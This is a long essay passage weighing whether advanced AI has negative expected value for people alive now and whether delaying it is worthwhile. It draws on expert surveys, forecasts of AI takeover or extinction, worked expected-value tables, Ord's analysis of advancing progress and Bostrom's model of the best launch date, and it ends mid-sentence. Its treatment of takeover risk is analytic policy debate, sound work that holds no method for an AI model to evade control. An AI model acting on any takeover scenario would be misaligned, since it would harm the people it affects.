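Good outcomes together got about twice the probability of bad ones. About two-thirds of the respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad, but nearly half of those still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Someone can therefore consistently think that AI will probably turn out well and that its expected value is negative.

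The 9% in the table is much lower than the mean of 16.2% that AI Impacts got in the same year by asking directly about extinction or disempowerment, though one would expect the two figures to be close. The medians were both 5%, so the gap probably comes from people who gave very high answers to one version and not the other. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it assigns different wordings at random to check for this, and that all three versions of the direct question had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. The medians therefore seem fairly robust to wording, and the means less so. Answers about timing depend even more on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the median date moved by more than 69 years when AI Impacts asked about automating all labour instead of about machine intelligence.

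Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard about AI's existential risk gave a mean of 50.5% before it started. People who are already worried are more likely to attend such an event, and they may also be more likely to answer a survey about AI's future. But AI Impacts probably reached too few researchers at the leading companies, which publish less than they used to, and some of those researchers are among the most worried.

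Smaller surveys show the same mixture. In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI's long-run effect on humanity. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5% expected it to be good, 19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if people carry on as usual. With pragmatic precautions, the number fell to five. These figures are less alarming than they look, because "catastrophic" included financial losses of more than $100 billion, about 0.3% of one year's American GDP, which is roughly what Furman thinks the data-centre boom has added.

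The American public is more pessimistic about AI than the experts. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which Portfolio also reports, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% said it was "somewhat" or "very" likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. These answers are consistent, because something can be useful every day and still be dangerous in the end. We can't derive a probability from the poll, since "somewhat likely" might mean 5% to one person and 60% to another, but it does show that many of the people who would bear the risk think it is serious.

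### Forecasts of catastrophe and of benefit

Some of the highest estimates come from people who have worked at the leading companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

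Williams estimates the risk of carrying on without restraint, whereas a forecaster who says 2% may be assuming that governments will intervene in time, as a commenter on Hanania's essay suspects. If so, the low estimate depends partly on regulation succeeding, and using it as a reason not to regulate would be circular.

In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback and sits on OpenAI's board, spoke of "meaningful risk" in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). His warning was more urgent in November, when Forbes Australia reported that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial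 deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both predictions concern capability, and faster progress could bring medical cures sooner as well as disasters.

Much of the new alarm comes from a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check how strong it is, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article also describes predictions of disaster within months as outliers, even among people who worry professionally about extreme risks.

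Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, are far less worried. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study in which 89 of them, along with other experts, put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at 0.38%, and the chance of it killing at least a tenth of humanity at 2.1%. But in 2023, a group of nine forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe that kills most people by 2200 at 30.5%. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the lower numbers are closer to the truth, but says predictions vary so much "because we are clueless".

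Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who considers 10% within a decade reasonable, agrees that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). This is a good reason to distrust any particular number, but it doesn't make the chance small. Someone who refuses to give any estimate also can't say whether AI's expected value is positive or negative.

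Forecasts of benefit have similar weaknesses. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more than the fax machine. Economists later found large gains to consumers and households, and Smith thinks AI sceptics are repeating the mistake. His analogy shows that early sceptics can be badly wrong, but early enthusiasts have been wrong too. Carollo and colleagues, who found so little effect on productivity to date, still consider large and lasting gains likely. In *Bubbel Trubbel*, a conversation published by Krugman (2026), the economist Jared Bernstein agrees that AI may transform productivity, although he thinks AI shares are probably a bubble. A bubble can ruin investors even when the technology is useful, as happened with the early internet.

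These economists have in mind gains like those from electricity or computers. More ambitious optimists expect AI to cure most diseases, and Bostrom's case for superintelligence depends on very large gains in lifespan, but nobody has more data on these outcomes than on extinction.

### How good past forecasts have been

Forecasts of what AI can do have a mixed record, and recent ones have tended to underestimate progress. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted AI milestones, and six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their predictions "just right". Forecasts for the end of 2025 were also mostly good. The median forecaster expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and the actual score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The forecasters were least accurate on cybersecurity, where they underestimated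 AI by 20 percentage points.

AI then progressed faster than almost everyone had predicted. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September. He reckons that superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey thought AI wouldn't solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but it did so within two years of the survey. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert had given AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040.

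The superforecasters' poor results weaken one reason for trusting their 0.38%. If they expected slow progress, they may have thought dangerous systems were unlikely to appear for a long time. But people who are right about test scores aren't necessarily right about catastrophe, which also depends on the systems' goals and how well people can control them. Todd and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

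Extinction forecasts can't be scored in the same way. If someone gives a 10% chance and nothing happens, the forecast may still have been reasonable, and if extinction does happen, nobody will be left to check. Forecasts of less extreme outcomes can also be misread. People have quoted 23% from Murphy and colleagues' panel as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts were in fact predicting what share of their fellow panellists would later say that progress had been rapid, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now words the result that way.

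### Why rare outcomes decide the sign

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania observes that people who think AI is a normal technology tend to look at market indicators, while people who expect it to save or destroy the world listen to insiders. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, he accepts that the insiders were right about how fast AI would improve, but asks why economic growth and job losses haven't followed.

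The lack of disruption is some evidence against very fast economic change. It is much weaker evidence against catastrophe, because the people who fear one mostly expect it to come from more capable systems than those now in use. Both sides predicted an ordinary 2026, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind about the risk by much.

Moderate effects also contribute very little to expected value if extreme ones are possible. Take the average probabilities that researchers gave in 2023, and suppose that an extremely good outcome is worth 100 units, a good one 10, a neutral one 0 and a bad one −10. These values are invented. Leaving aside the extremely bad outcome, the total is:

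0.23 × 100 + 0.29 × 10 + 0.18 × (−10) = 23 + 2.9 − 1.8 = 24.1

The two moderate outcomes together add only 1.1 units, although they account for almost half of the probability. A 9% chance of an extremely bad outcome outweighs the total of 24.1 units if that outcome is worse than about −268. So the average respondent's probabilities imply a negative expected value only if extinction is more than about 2.7 times as bad as an extremely good outcome is good.

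AI's expected value depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe. In a calculation with two outcomes, a person with forty years left to live gains a benefit worth *G* extra years if AI goes well and loses all forty if it goes badly. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, the expected value in years is (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × 40.

| Chance of catastrophe | Who gives it | If the gain is 2 years | If the gain is 10 years |
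|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Superforecasters' study | +1.8 | +9.8 |
| 1% | AI researchers, lower quartile | +1.6 | +9.5 |
| 10% | AI researchers, median | −2.2 | +5.0 |
| 25% | AI researchers, upper quartile | −8.5 | −2.5 |
| 50% | Irving | −19.0 | −15.0 |

The expected value changes from positive to negative at a probability of *G* / (*G* + 40), which is 4.8% for a gain of two years and 20% for a gain of ten. Both probabilities lie between the lower and upper quartiles of the researchers' answers. Two well-informed people could therefore agree on all the measurements and still disagree about whether AI is worth having.

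The table simplifies in two important ways. The researchers' percentages cover permanent disempowerment as well as death, and some people might survive disempowerment with tolerable lives, which would make the loss smaller than forty years. The size of the gain and the chance of catastrophe are also probably linked. Another commenter on Hanania's essay argues that an AI clever enough to cure all diseases is also much more likely to be capable of killing us, and that in many of the futures without extinction, AI never becomes superhuman and not much changes. If that is right, combining the largest gain with the smallest risk is a mistake.

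### How firmly the premise can be held

The belief that AI's expected value is negative for people alive now is reasonable but not established. Somebody who accepts the median researcher's 10% chance of catastrophe and expects benefits on the scale of earlier technologies should probably conclude that it is negative. But expecting great advances in medicine can lead to the opposite conclusion, even with the same 10%. If a good outcome would double the forty years people have left, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 50% for the expected value to be negative. Without catastrophe, the harms measured so far are too small to make AI harmful on balance. Job losses and cyberattacks might become bad enough to do so, but they were far from that by late 2026.

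The premise is stronger on an impersonal view that includes future generations, at least if humanity would do well without AI. Suppose that people could flourish for another 100,000 years, and that AI's only benefit is to make this flourishing start a century sooner. The gain is then a thousandth of what extinction would destroy, so an extinction risk above about 0.1% makes AI's expected value negative. Even the superforecasters' estimate is higher.

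But without AI, pandemics, nuclear war or some other danger might eventually destroy humanity. If AI could prevent these, it would be worth having as long as it removed more risk of extinction than it added. A person who accepts the median researcher's 10% and reads it as a chance of extinction would have to believe that AI removes more than ten percentage points of risk from other dangers to think it worth having on these grounds. It may, but none of the surveys asked researchers how much risk AI would remove.

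## What inevitability implies about delay

If AI is harmful in expectation for people now living and will exist one day, that does not settle whether delaying it is worthwhile. Delay may seem pointless because the harm will come anyway, or obviously right because later harm sounds better than earlier harm. Each conclusion is correct in a special case, but neither follows in general.

### When inevitability makes delay pointless

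If nothing anyone did could change the date of AI's arrival, every treaty, campaign and resignation meant to delay it would be wasted. People could still influence how companies build AI and who controls it, but not when it arrives. If AI is inevitable in this sense, there is no case for trying to delay it, even if it is terrible.

The prediction that AI will exist some day implies that any delay will end, but not that it will be short. It also removes one objection to delay. Some people fear that if AI research halted, it would never start again and humanity would lose the benefits for good. Grace reports this worry and finds it wild. Anyone certain that AI will come can't share it, because on their view a halt only postpones the benefits.

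If no single actor can stop AI, restraint by one company or country will gain less time, but it may still gain some. Grace quotes a prediction by Yudkowsky that if the companies most worried about AI backed off, a less careful one would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Yudkowsky argues that such a delay doesn't solve the problem, and he is right that postponing a disaster doesn't prevent it. But even by his estimate, the delay could give eight billion people another year of life.

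Companies have already delayed particular systems. OpenAI paused the training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users, and its largest planned training run reportedly stayed on hold while it added safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. This is weak evidence that such pauses delay the date when any developer first reaches a given capability, because a rival that kept working during those two weeks may have reached it just as soon as it would have without the pause.

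### Where the comparison with death breaks down

Borretti's comparison with death shows that inevitability alone is no reason to hurry. It is less useful for judging whether delay is worthwhile, because death has features that AI may lack.

Death takes away every later year, so postponing it by a year gains a year of life. Postponing many other bad events has no such benefit. A person who needs a tooth pulled gains nothing by waiting a month if the extraction will hurt just as much, and is worse off if the infection spreads in the meantime.

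AI also differs from death in that delaying it may postpone large benefits, whereas delaying death postpones none for the person who dies. Even a short delay to medical progress can be fatal for some patients. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

Even for death, the value of delay depends on what the extra time is like. People usually want more years because they expect those years to be good, and some who expect only pain do not want them. The comparison fits AI best if AI will kill everyone or leave them permanently worse off, and if life until then is worth living.

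### Arguments that the timetable is fixed

Few writers say outright that AI's arrival date can't be changed. More often they assume it when they go from "AI can't be stopped" to "there is no point in trying to slow it". Grace suspects that this is part of a wider habit, among people who think about AI risk, of treating any nonzero force as unlimited. They conclude that any economic pressure to build AI is irresistible, and that a regulation is worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects. She concedes that this may be unfair. But the forces are finite, and how much a given effort would delay AI is a quantitative question.

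She also argues that even a year or two could be worth a great deal. Safety researchers and policymakers would get more done, and their useful work would add up to a lot even if it took only a tiny part of humanity's extra time. Relations between rival countries change often, so an agreement that is impossible now may become possible. Public opinion can change even faster, as it did in February 2020 when people realised how serious the coronavirus was. If the public came to support slowing AI during a one-year delay, it might allow several more years.

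These reasons are strongest for someone who expects disaster by default. If the present course leads to certain doom, almost any random change in politics or opinion can only help. But if it leads to a fairly good outcome, such changes could also make things worse, and delay risks exposing AI development to a war or a more reckless government.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the most forceful case for inevitability in *The future of AI is already written*. They write on behalf of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, and they compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley. Part of their evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult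 in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The paper also cites the Aztecs, who had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years but had irrigation, currency, tax officials and the number zero when Cortés arrived.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single actor can stop a technology. If Bell had given up, Gray would have had a telephone at almost the same time. But simultaneous invention doesn't show what would have happened if everyone working on telephones had agreed to wait. Comparing civilisations supports only the claim that certain inventions come eventually. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia some two thousand years before it appeared in Mesoamerica. Nobody chose that gap, which probably reflects geography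 and chance, but it is hard to reconcile with a fixed timetable for inventions.

Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. If inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist, their timing depends on when those prerequisites arrive. For AI, these include enormous numbers of specialised chips, whose supply governments can restrict.

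They accept that delay is possible. They write that barriers in the stream "will only delay the inevitable", and that states may manage to delay or regulate a technology they can't forgo. They oppose delay because they expect full automation to bring medical cures that could greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people alive today. This is an argument about AI's value, and someone who thinks AI is harmful on balance has no reason to accept it.

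A technology can remain undeveloped long after it becomes possible, which Sam Altman's brief statement of technological determinism leaves out. He told The New York Times in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible" (quoted in Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable*). Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but according to Grace, nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The example also shows how much harm can result when a good technology is late.

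Critics of Mechanize doubt that the past determines what people can do in future. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that determinists ignore how humanity's ability to act together could change. Humanity is not very coordinated now, but a better coordinated civilisation could choose its path through the available technologies. Borretti adds that the historical trends cited as leading to superintelligence could equally lead to humans who enhance their own minds or upload them to computers.

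*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) concludes that prominent debates about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, rather than about AI itself. This seems true of the exchange with Mechanize, in which both sides could agree on every date and still disagree about what a determined group of governments could do.

Another argument is that if AI is worth trillions of dollars, somebody will build it. Borretti replies that humans wouldn't receive those benefits, because superintelligent machines would end up running the economy for themselves. Grace argues similarly that a machine likely to destroy its makers is useless to them, so they would build it only by mistake. Both replies work if disaster is nearly certain and the builders know it. If the chance of disaster is much lower, an ambitious company or government might think the benefits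 are worth the risk, and accurate information wouldn't be enough to persuade it to wait.

In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe (2025) argues that technology results from human choices, and that people could decide not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) until they are far more confident that it is safe. He defines AGI as AI that matches the smartest humans at almost everything, works independently for more than a month, and is faster and cheaper than they are. He cites as precedents weapons and experiments that governments or scientists have renounced, but admits that AI would be harder to monitor and is more valuable than most of them. He would prefer countries to agree in advance on the warning signs that should trigger a pause, rather than pause immediately, which he considers neither feasible nor quite warranted yet.

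Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, replied to Sharpe that treating a moratorium as unrealistic makes it less realistic. The belief that AI is inevitable can likewise be partly self-fulfilling. If every company thinks that AI is coming soon regardless, each has a reason to try to build it first, and AI comes sooner. The belief may still be true, but the fact that many executives hold it is poor evidence for it, since they would act the same way if their belief were the only thing making it true.

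### Three harm profiles

If the date can move, the value of moving it depends on how AI's harms and benefits are spread over time. Suppose a group of people have forty years left to live, and a year without AI counts as zero. If *V*(*d*) is the total value to them when AI arrives after *d* years, the value of a delay of *d* years is *V*(*d*) − *V*(0).

Suppose for now that waiting changes only the date, so that AI has the same effects in the same order whenever it comes. Three invented technologies all have negative totals if they arrive today:

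- A permanent harm costs 1 unit a year from arrival onwards. The total is −40 if it arrives now and −30 if it arrives in ten years, so a ten-year delay gains 10.
- A one-off harm costs 20 units on arrival and nothing afterwards. The total is −20 at either date, so a ten-year delay gains nothing.
- A long transition costs 1 unit a year for thirty years and then brings a gain of 2 units a year. If it starts now, the total is −30 + 2 × 10 = −10. If it starts in ten years, the people live through all thirty bad years and die before the good ones, for a total of −30. A ten-year delay costs them 20.

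The totals for other delays are:

| Arrival after | Permanent harm | One-off harm | Long transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | −40 | −20 | −10 |
| 5 years | −35 | −20 | −20 |
| 10 years | −30 | −20 | −30 |
| 20 years | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| 30 years | −10 | −20 | −10 |
| 35 years | −5 | −20 | −5 |
| 40 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Delaying the permanent harm always helps, and each extra year helps by the same amount. Delaying the one-off harm helps only if the harm shrinks in the meantime or the delay is so long that these people never experience it. With the long transition, a delay helps people only if it lasts more than thirty years. A delay of exactly thirty years leaves them as badly off as no delay, and a shorter one makes them worse off, so a campaign that could win only ten years would harm the people it was meant to help.

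Postponing AI by one year removes the last year of AI's effects from these people's lives, because the earlier effects still happen, only a year later. So a short delay is good if AI would have made their last year worse than a year without it. Their last year with AI is 1 unit worse than a year without it under the permanent harm, no different under the one-off harm, and 2 units better under the long transition, which explains the results in the table.

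If AI had the same expected effect every year, a negative expected value would imply that delay is good, because the final year would be as bad as the average. That inference fails when the effects change over time, and the history of earlier technologies suggests that they often do. British real wages were flat from 1800 to 1830 and then rose for the rest of the century, which looks more like a long transition than permanent harm.

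The rule also means that people of different ages can have opposite interests. With the long transition, someone with twenty years left dies before the good years begin, so a ten-year delay improves their total from −20 to −10. A child with seventy years left gets forty good years if the technology arrives now and thirty if it arrives in ten years, so the delay reduces their total from +50 to +30. If AI's main benefit were a quick cure for diseases of old age, these interests would be reversed, because the old would have the most to lose by waiting.

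Extinction is a permanent harm to the people it kills, though it can look like a one-off harm because it happens once. They lose every year they would otherwise have had, so delaying extinction by ten years gives each of them up to ten more years of life. This is why Borretti's comparison with death works. A wave of layoffs from which everyone eventually recovers is much closer to a one-off harm, and postponing the same layoffs from 2028 to 2038 would achieve very little by itself.

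AI might cause a long transition, a catastrophe or neither, so the value of delaying it is the average of the values of delay in each case, weighted by probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance of the permanent harm and an 80% chance of the long transition. AI's expected value if it arrives now is 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × (−10) = −16. A ten-year delay is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−20) = −14, so it raises the expected loss from 16 to 30. A negative expected value is therefore not enough to justify delay.

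### Delaying a beneficial technology

Nor does AI have to be harmful on balance for delay to be worthwhile. Take a technology that brings 1 unit a year over the same forty years, but has a 10% chance of causing a disaster instead, at a cost of 200 units. Its expected value today is positive:

0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 200 = 36 − 20 = +16

If ten years of work reduced the chance of disaster to 2%, people would lose ten years of benefits but still come out ahead:

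0.98 × 30 − 0.02 × 200 = 29.4 − 4 = +25.4

The delay is worth 9.4 units. If the work reduced the chance of disaster only from 10% to 8%, the expected value would fall to 11.6 and the delay would be a mistake. The delay breaks even when the chance falls to about 6%. A two-year delay gives up fewer benefits, so the chance only has to fall to about 9.2%.

This is roughly how Amodei can expect AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and still ask for slower progress. According to The Indian Express, he believes that "an extra year or two" of safety work by companies before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By this calculation, the delay is worthwhile if the work succeeds even modestly, but not if nobody does it, since people would then lose two years of benefits and face the same danger at the end.

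So negative expected value is neither sufficient nor necessary for delay to be good. To justify delay, someone who believes AI is harmful still has to show that its last years would be bad or that waiting makes it safer. Someone who believes AI is beneficial can reject delay only by showing that waiting would not make it safer by enough to make up for the lost time.

### Ord on advancing progress

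Forty years is too short a window for anyone who also cares about future generations. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord considers the whole future of humanity. He imagines a burst of effort that puts science, technology, institutions and moral norms one year ahead of where they would have been. If life generally gets better over time, people in every later year will be better off than people in that year would have been otherwise. But humanity will end one day, and Ord argues that the value of the extra progress depends on whether the end comes a year earlier too.

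Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, so that the area under the curve is the total value of the future. Advancing progress by a year shifts the curve to the left. Humanity skips the coming year at its present level, and then goes through all the later levels a year early. If the end comes on a fixed date, there is room for one extra year after the last one in the original future. Write *v*₀ for the value of a year now and *v*τ for the value of a year at the end. The change in total value is approximately:

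- *v*τ − *v*₀ if the date of the end is fixed
- −*v*₀ if the end also comes a year earlier

Suppose a year now is worth 1 unit and a final year is worth 10. Advancing progress by a year then gains 9 units if the end date is fixed, but loses 1 if the end also comes a year earlier. Forethought's essay compares that loss to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

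An asteroid or the death of the sun would end humanity at a time that doesn't depend on progress. A nuclear war, or an invention that destroys whoever discovers it, would come sooner if progress were faster. Ord doesn't try to decide which kind of end is more likely, and he insists that he is not arguing against progress. He describes himself as a natural optimist who found a gap in the usual argument for it.

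The formulas also apply to delay, with the signs reversed. In the example, holding back all progress by a year gains 1 unit if the end moves and loses 9 if it doesn't, so pure delay is worthwhile only if the end is more than 90% likely to move. Ord makes the same calculation for speeding up, and notes that if final years are ten times as good as present ones, a 10% chance that the end is fixed is enough to make advancing progress good in expectation.

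Borretti's comparison with death fits the case where delaying AI also delays humanity's end. If AI will destroy humanity soon after it arrives, whenever that is, then delaying it by a year gives humanity an extra year, and AI's inevitability doesn't reduce that gain. But if humanity has a good chance of surviving AI and then flourishing until some fixed date, a year's delay replaces one of the best years with an ordinary one. The rule from the forty-year window gives the same result, because people who will die of old age at a certain time also have a fixed end.

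On an impersonal view, though, a delay's effect on the risk of extinction matters much more than the delay itself. Ord calculates that if humanity would otherwise last a million years, advancing progress by one year is about as valuable as raising the chance of surviving the present dangers by one in a million. This assumes that the date of humanity's end is fixed and that humanity spends most of its future at a high level of value. On the same assumptions, delaying progress by a year would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about one in a million, and a delay that increased the risk by that much would be twice as bad as one that didn't affect it.

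### Objections to Ord's result

A commenter on Ord's essay pointed out that its argument assumes that present years are good. If the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives, and progress will eventually end factory farming, then humanity should want to skip the present period. Ord replied that this could well be correct, though it is very different from the usual case for progress. The objection gives anyone who thinks the world does more harm than good each year a reason to oppose delaying AI, even if they expect AI to end humanity.

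Another commenter doubted that anything people do today could make a difference thousands of years from now, and thought the model too speculative to guide decisions. Ord answered that what life will be like in the year 3000 depends on how far civilisation has developed, not on the date, and that if all of civilisation were a year ahead, it is hard to see what would cancel the lead.

A third reader showed that the result doesn't need a smooth, predictable future. Suppose that progress moves up and down at random, and that the chance of extinction at any moment depends only on how far progress has gone. Let *P* be the probability that humanity will reach some higher level of progress before it dies out. Then:

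value of the future from here = value of the years before reaching the higher level + *P* × value of the future from that level

If humanity is certain to reach the higher level, *P* is 1, and jumping there immediately only loses the years in between. That loss happens now, so the argument doesn't depend on predicting the distant future. If *P* is much lower than 1, because humanity might collapse first, jumping ahead can be worthwhile because it secures a future that humanity might otherwise never reach.

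The formula reverses the usual argument from inevitability. The more certain it is that AI will arrive some day, the less there is to gain by building it now, and the more the years before it arrives count in favour of waiting. This holds if the future after AI would be the same whenever it arrived, and if no outside event sets a deadline. A better argument for hurrying would be that AI is not inevitable and humanity might miss its chance to build it.

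Some commenters argued that without progress a society may decline and become more vulnerable, because institutions decay, populations age and new threats appear. Ord accepts that progress may be better than stagnation, but this is a different question from whether the same progress is better a year earlier or later. He also thinks that a need for steady growth would justify speeding up a stagnant economy but might justify slowing down a very fast one.

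Ord himself points out that advancing progress by a year might let humanity skip the coming year's dangers instead of facing them a year sooner, which would favour speed. Delay would then add another year of exposure to present dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. If those dangers are large and AI would remove them, waiting could be worse even though AI brings its own.

### Changing which kinds of progress come first

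The most practical objection was that nobody can advance or delay all progress together. People can only affect particular parts of it, though some ways of doing so are surprisingly powerful. Ord largely agrees, and thinks people should consider changing the order in which different kinds of progress arrive. If advancing everything would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts must be even worse. He suggests that this may be a reason to advance moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even to delay technological, economic and scientific progress.

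A slowdown limited to AI is a change of this kind. Courts, vaccines and safety research could continue to improve during the slowdown, so delaying AI by a year would not leave the rest of the world a year behind. The case for delaying AI is therefore stronger than Ord's result for progress in general suggests. Delay also sacrifices less if other research can deliver some of AI's benefits. Grace thinks that existing AI methods, applied to medicine, could do a lot for health and longevity without more general systems. But the advantage of delay shrinks if safety research needs better AI, or if a broad regulation also slows harmless uses.

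Sharpe discusses proposals to reorder progress within AI. One, from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, is to build systems that combine at most two of autonomy, generality and high intelligence. AlphaFold, for example, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent without being general or autonomous. Another, from the programmer Vitalik Buterin, is to develop defensive technologies first, so that society is harder to attack when more dangerous systems appear. Sharpe admits he doesn't know how to stop enough companies and countries from choosing a more dangerous path.

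Barnett and colleagues think people cannot choose which technologies prevail in the long run. They argue that autonomous machines will eventually outcompete tools that need an operator, because a vacuum cleaner needs a person in every room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects this determinism and argues that people can favour some technologies over others. Both could be right, Drago about the next ten years and Barnett and colleagues about the next hundred. Changing the order of progress only requires safer technologies to come first, even if the others arrive later.

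One commenter argued that economic growth, democracy and more equal values may strengthen one another, so holding one back also weakens the others. Another compared steering technology to central planning, which failed partly because planners never knew enough. Both objections are stronger against trying to choose the whole course of progress than against slowing a few AI companies. Slowing those companies would require knowing only which systems are dangerous, though even that is difficult when the same model can design a drug and attack a power grid.

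## Models of the best date for superintelligence

If waiting makes AI safer, there must come a point when another year of waiting does more harm than good. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom tries to calculate when that point comes. He counts only people alive now and looks for the launch date that would give them the most years of life on average. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

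### Launch now or never

Bostrom begins with only two options, launching superintelligence today or never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. If the launch goes well, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who always faced that risk would live for about 1,400 years on average. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the probability of universal death, launching raises life expectancy if

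(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%.

A more general version allows for the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ the yearly chance after a successful one (1/1,400). Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. Launching is then better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀)

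The fraction is the total value of the life people can expect without superintelligence, divided by the total value if superintelligence goes well. If life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now, the limit on *x* rises to 98.6%. If success adds only 20 years of life instead of 1,360, the limit falls to 33%, or to 67% if life after superintelligence is also twice as good.

The 97% is so high mostly because 1,400 is much larger than 40. In the comments on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom says he picked the 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily to show that life expectancy can rise even at quite high risk. The comparison also leaves out the option of launching later, which could be better still, just as a patient who is right to want an operation may also be right to wait for a better surgeon.

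### When to stop waiting

Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall as safety research advances. Let *p* be the chance that a launch on a given date would kill everyone, and suppose that it falls continuously at a rate *r*. If the launch comes after *t* years, the expected years of life are

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*) / *m*₁

The first term is the number of years that people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow.

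The best date is easiest to find by asking what one more year of waiting would do, with every gain and loss measured as a share of those 1,400 years. The year lowers the risk of catastrophe by *rp*. But each person also has a chance *m*₀ of dying during it, and loses the long life if the launch would have succeeded, which costs *m*₀(1 − *p*). The year of waiting is itself a year of life, worth 1/1,400 of the prize, or *m*₁. People should therefore stop waiting when

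*rp* = *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁

Setting the derivative of *E*(*t*) to zero gives the same condition. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls continuously at 10% a year:

| Risk if launched | Years waited so far | Fall in risk from another year | Cost of another year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 30% | 5.1 | 3.0 points | 1.7 points |
| 19.4% | 9.5 | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |
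| 10% | 16.1 | 1.0 point | 2.2 points |

The launch is best at a risk of about 19%, after nine and a half years. Bostrom's appendix solves the same equation for the date:

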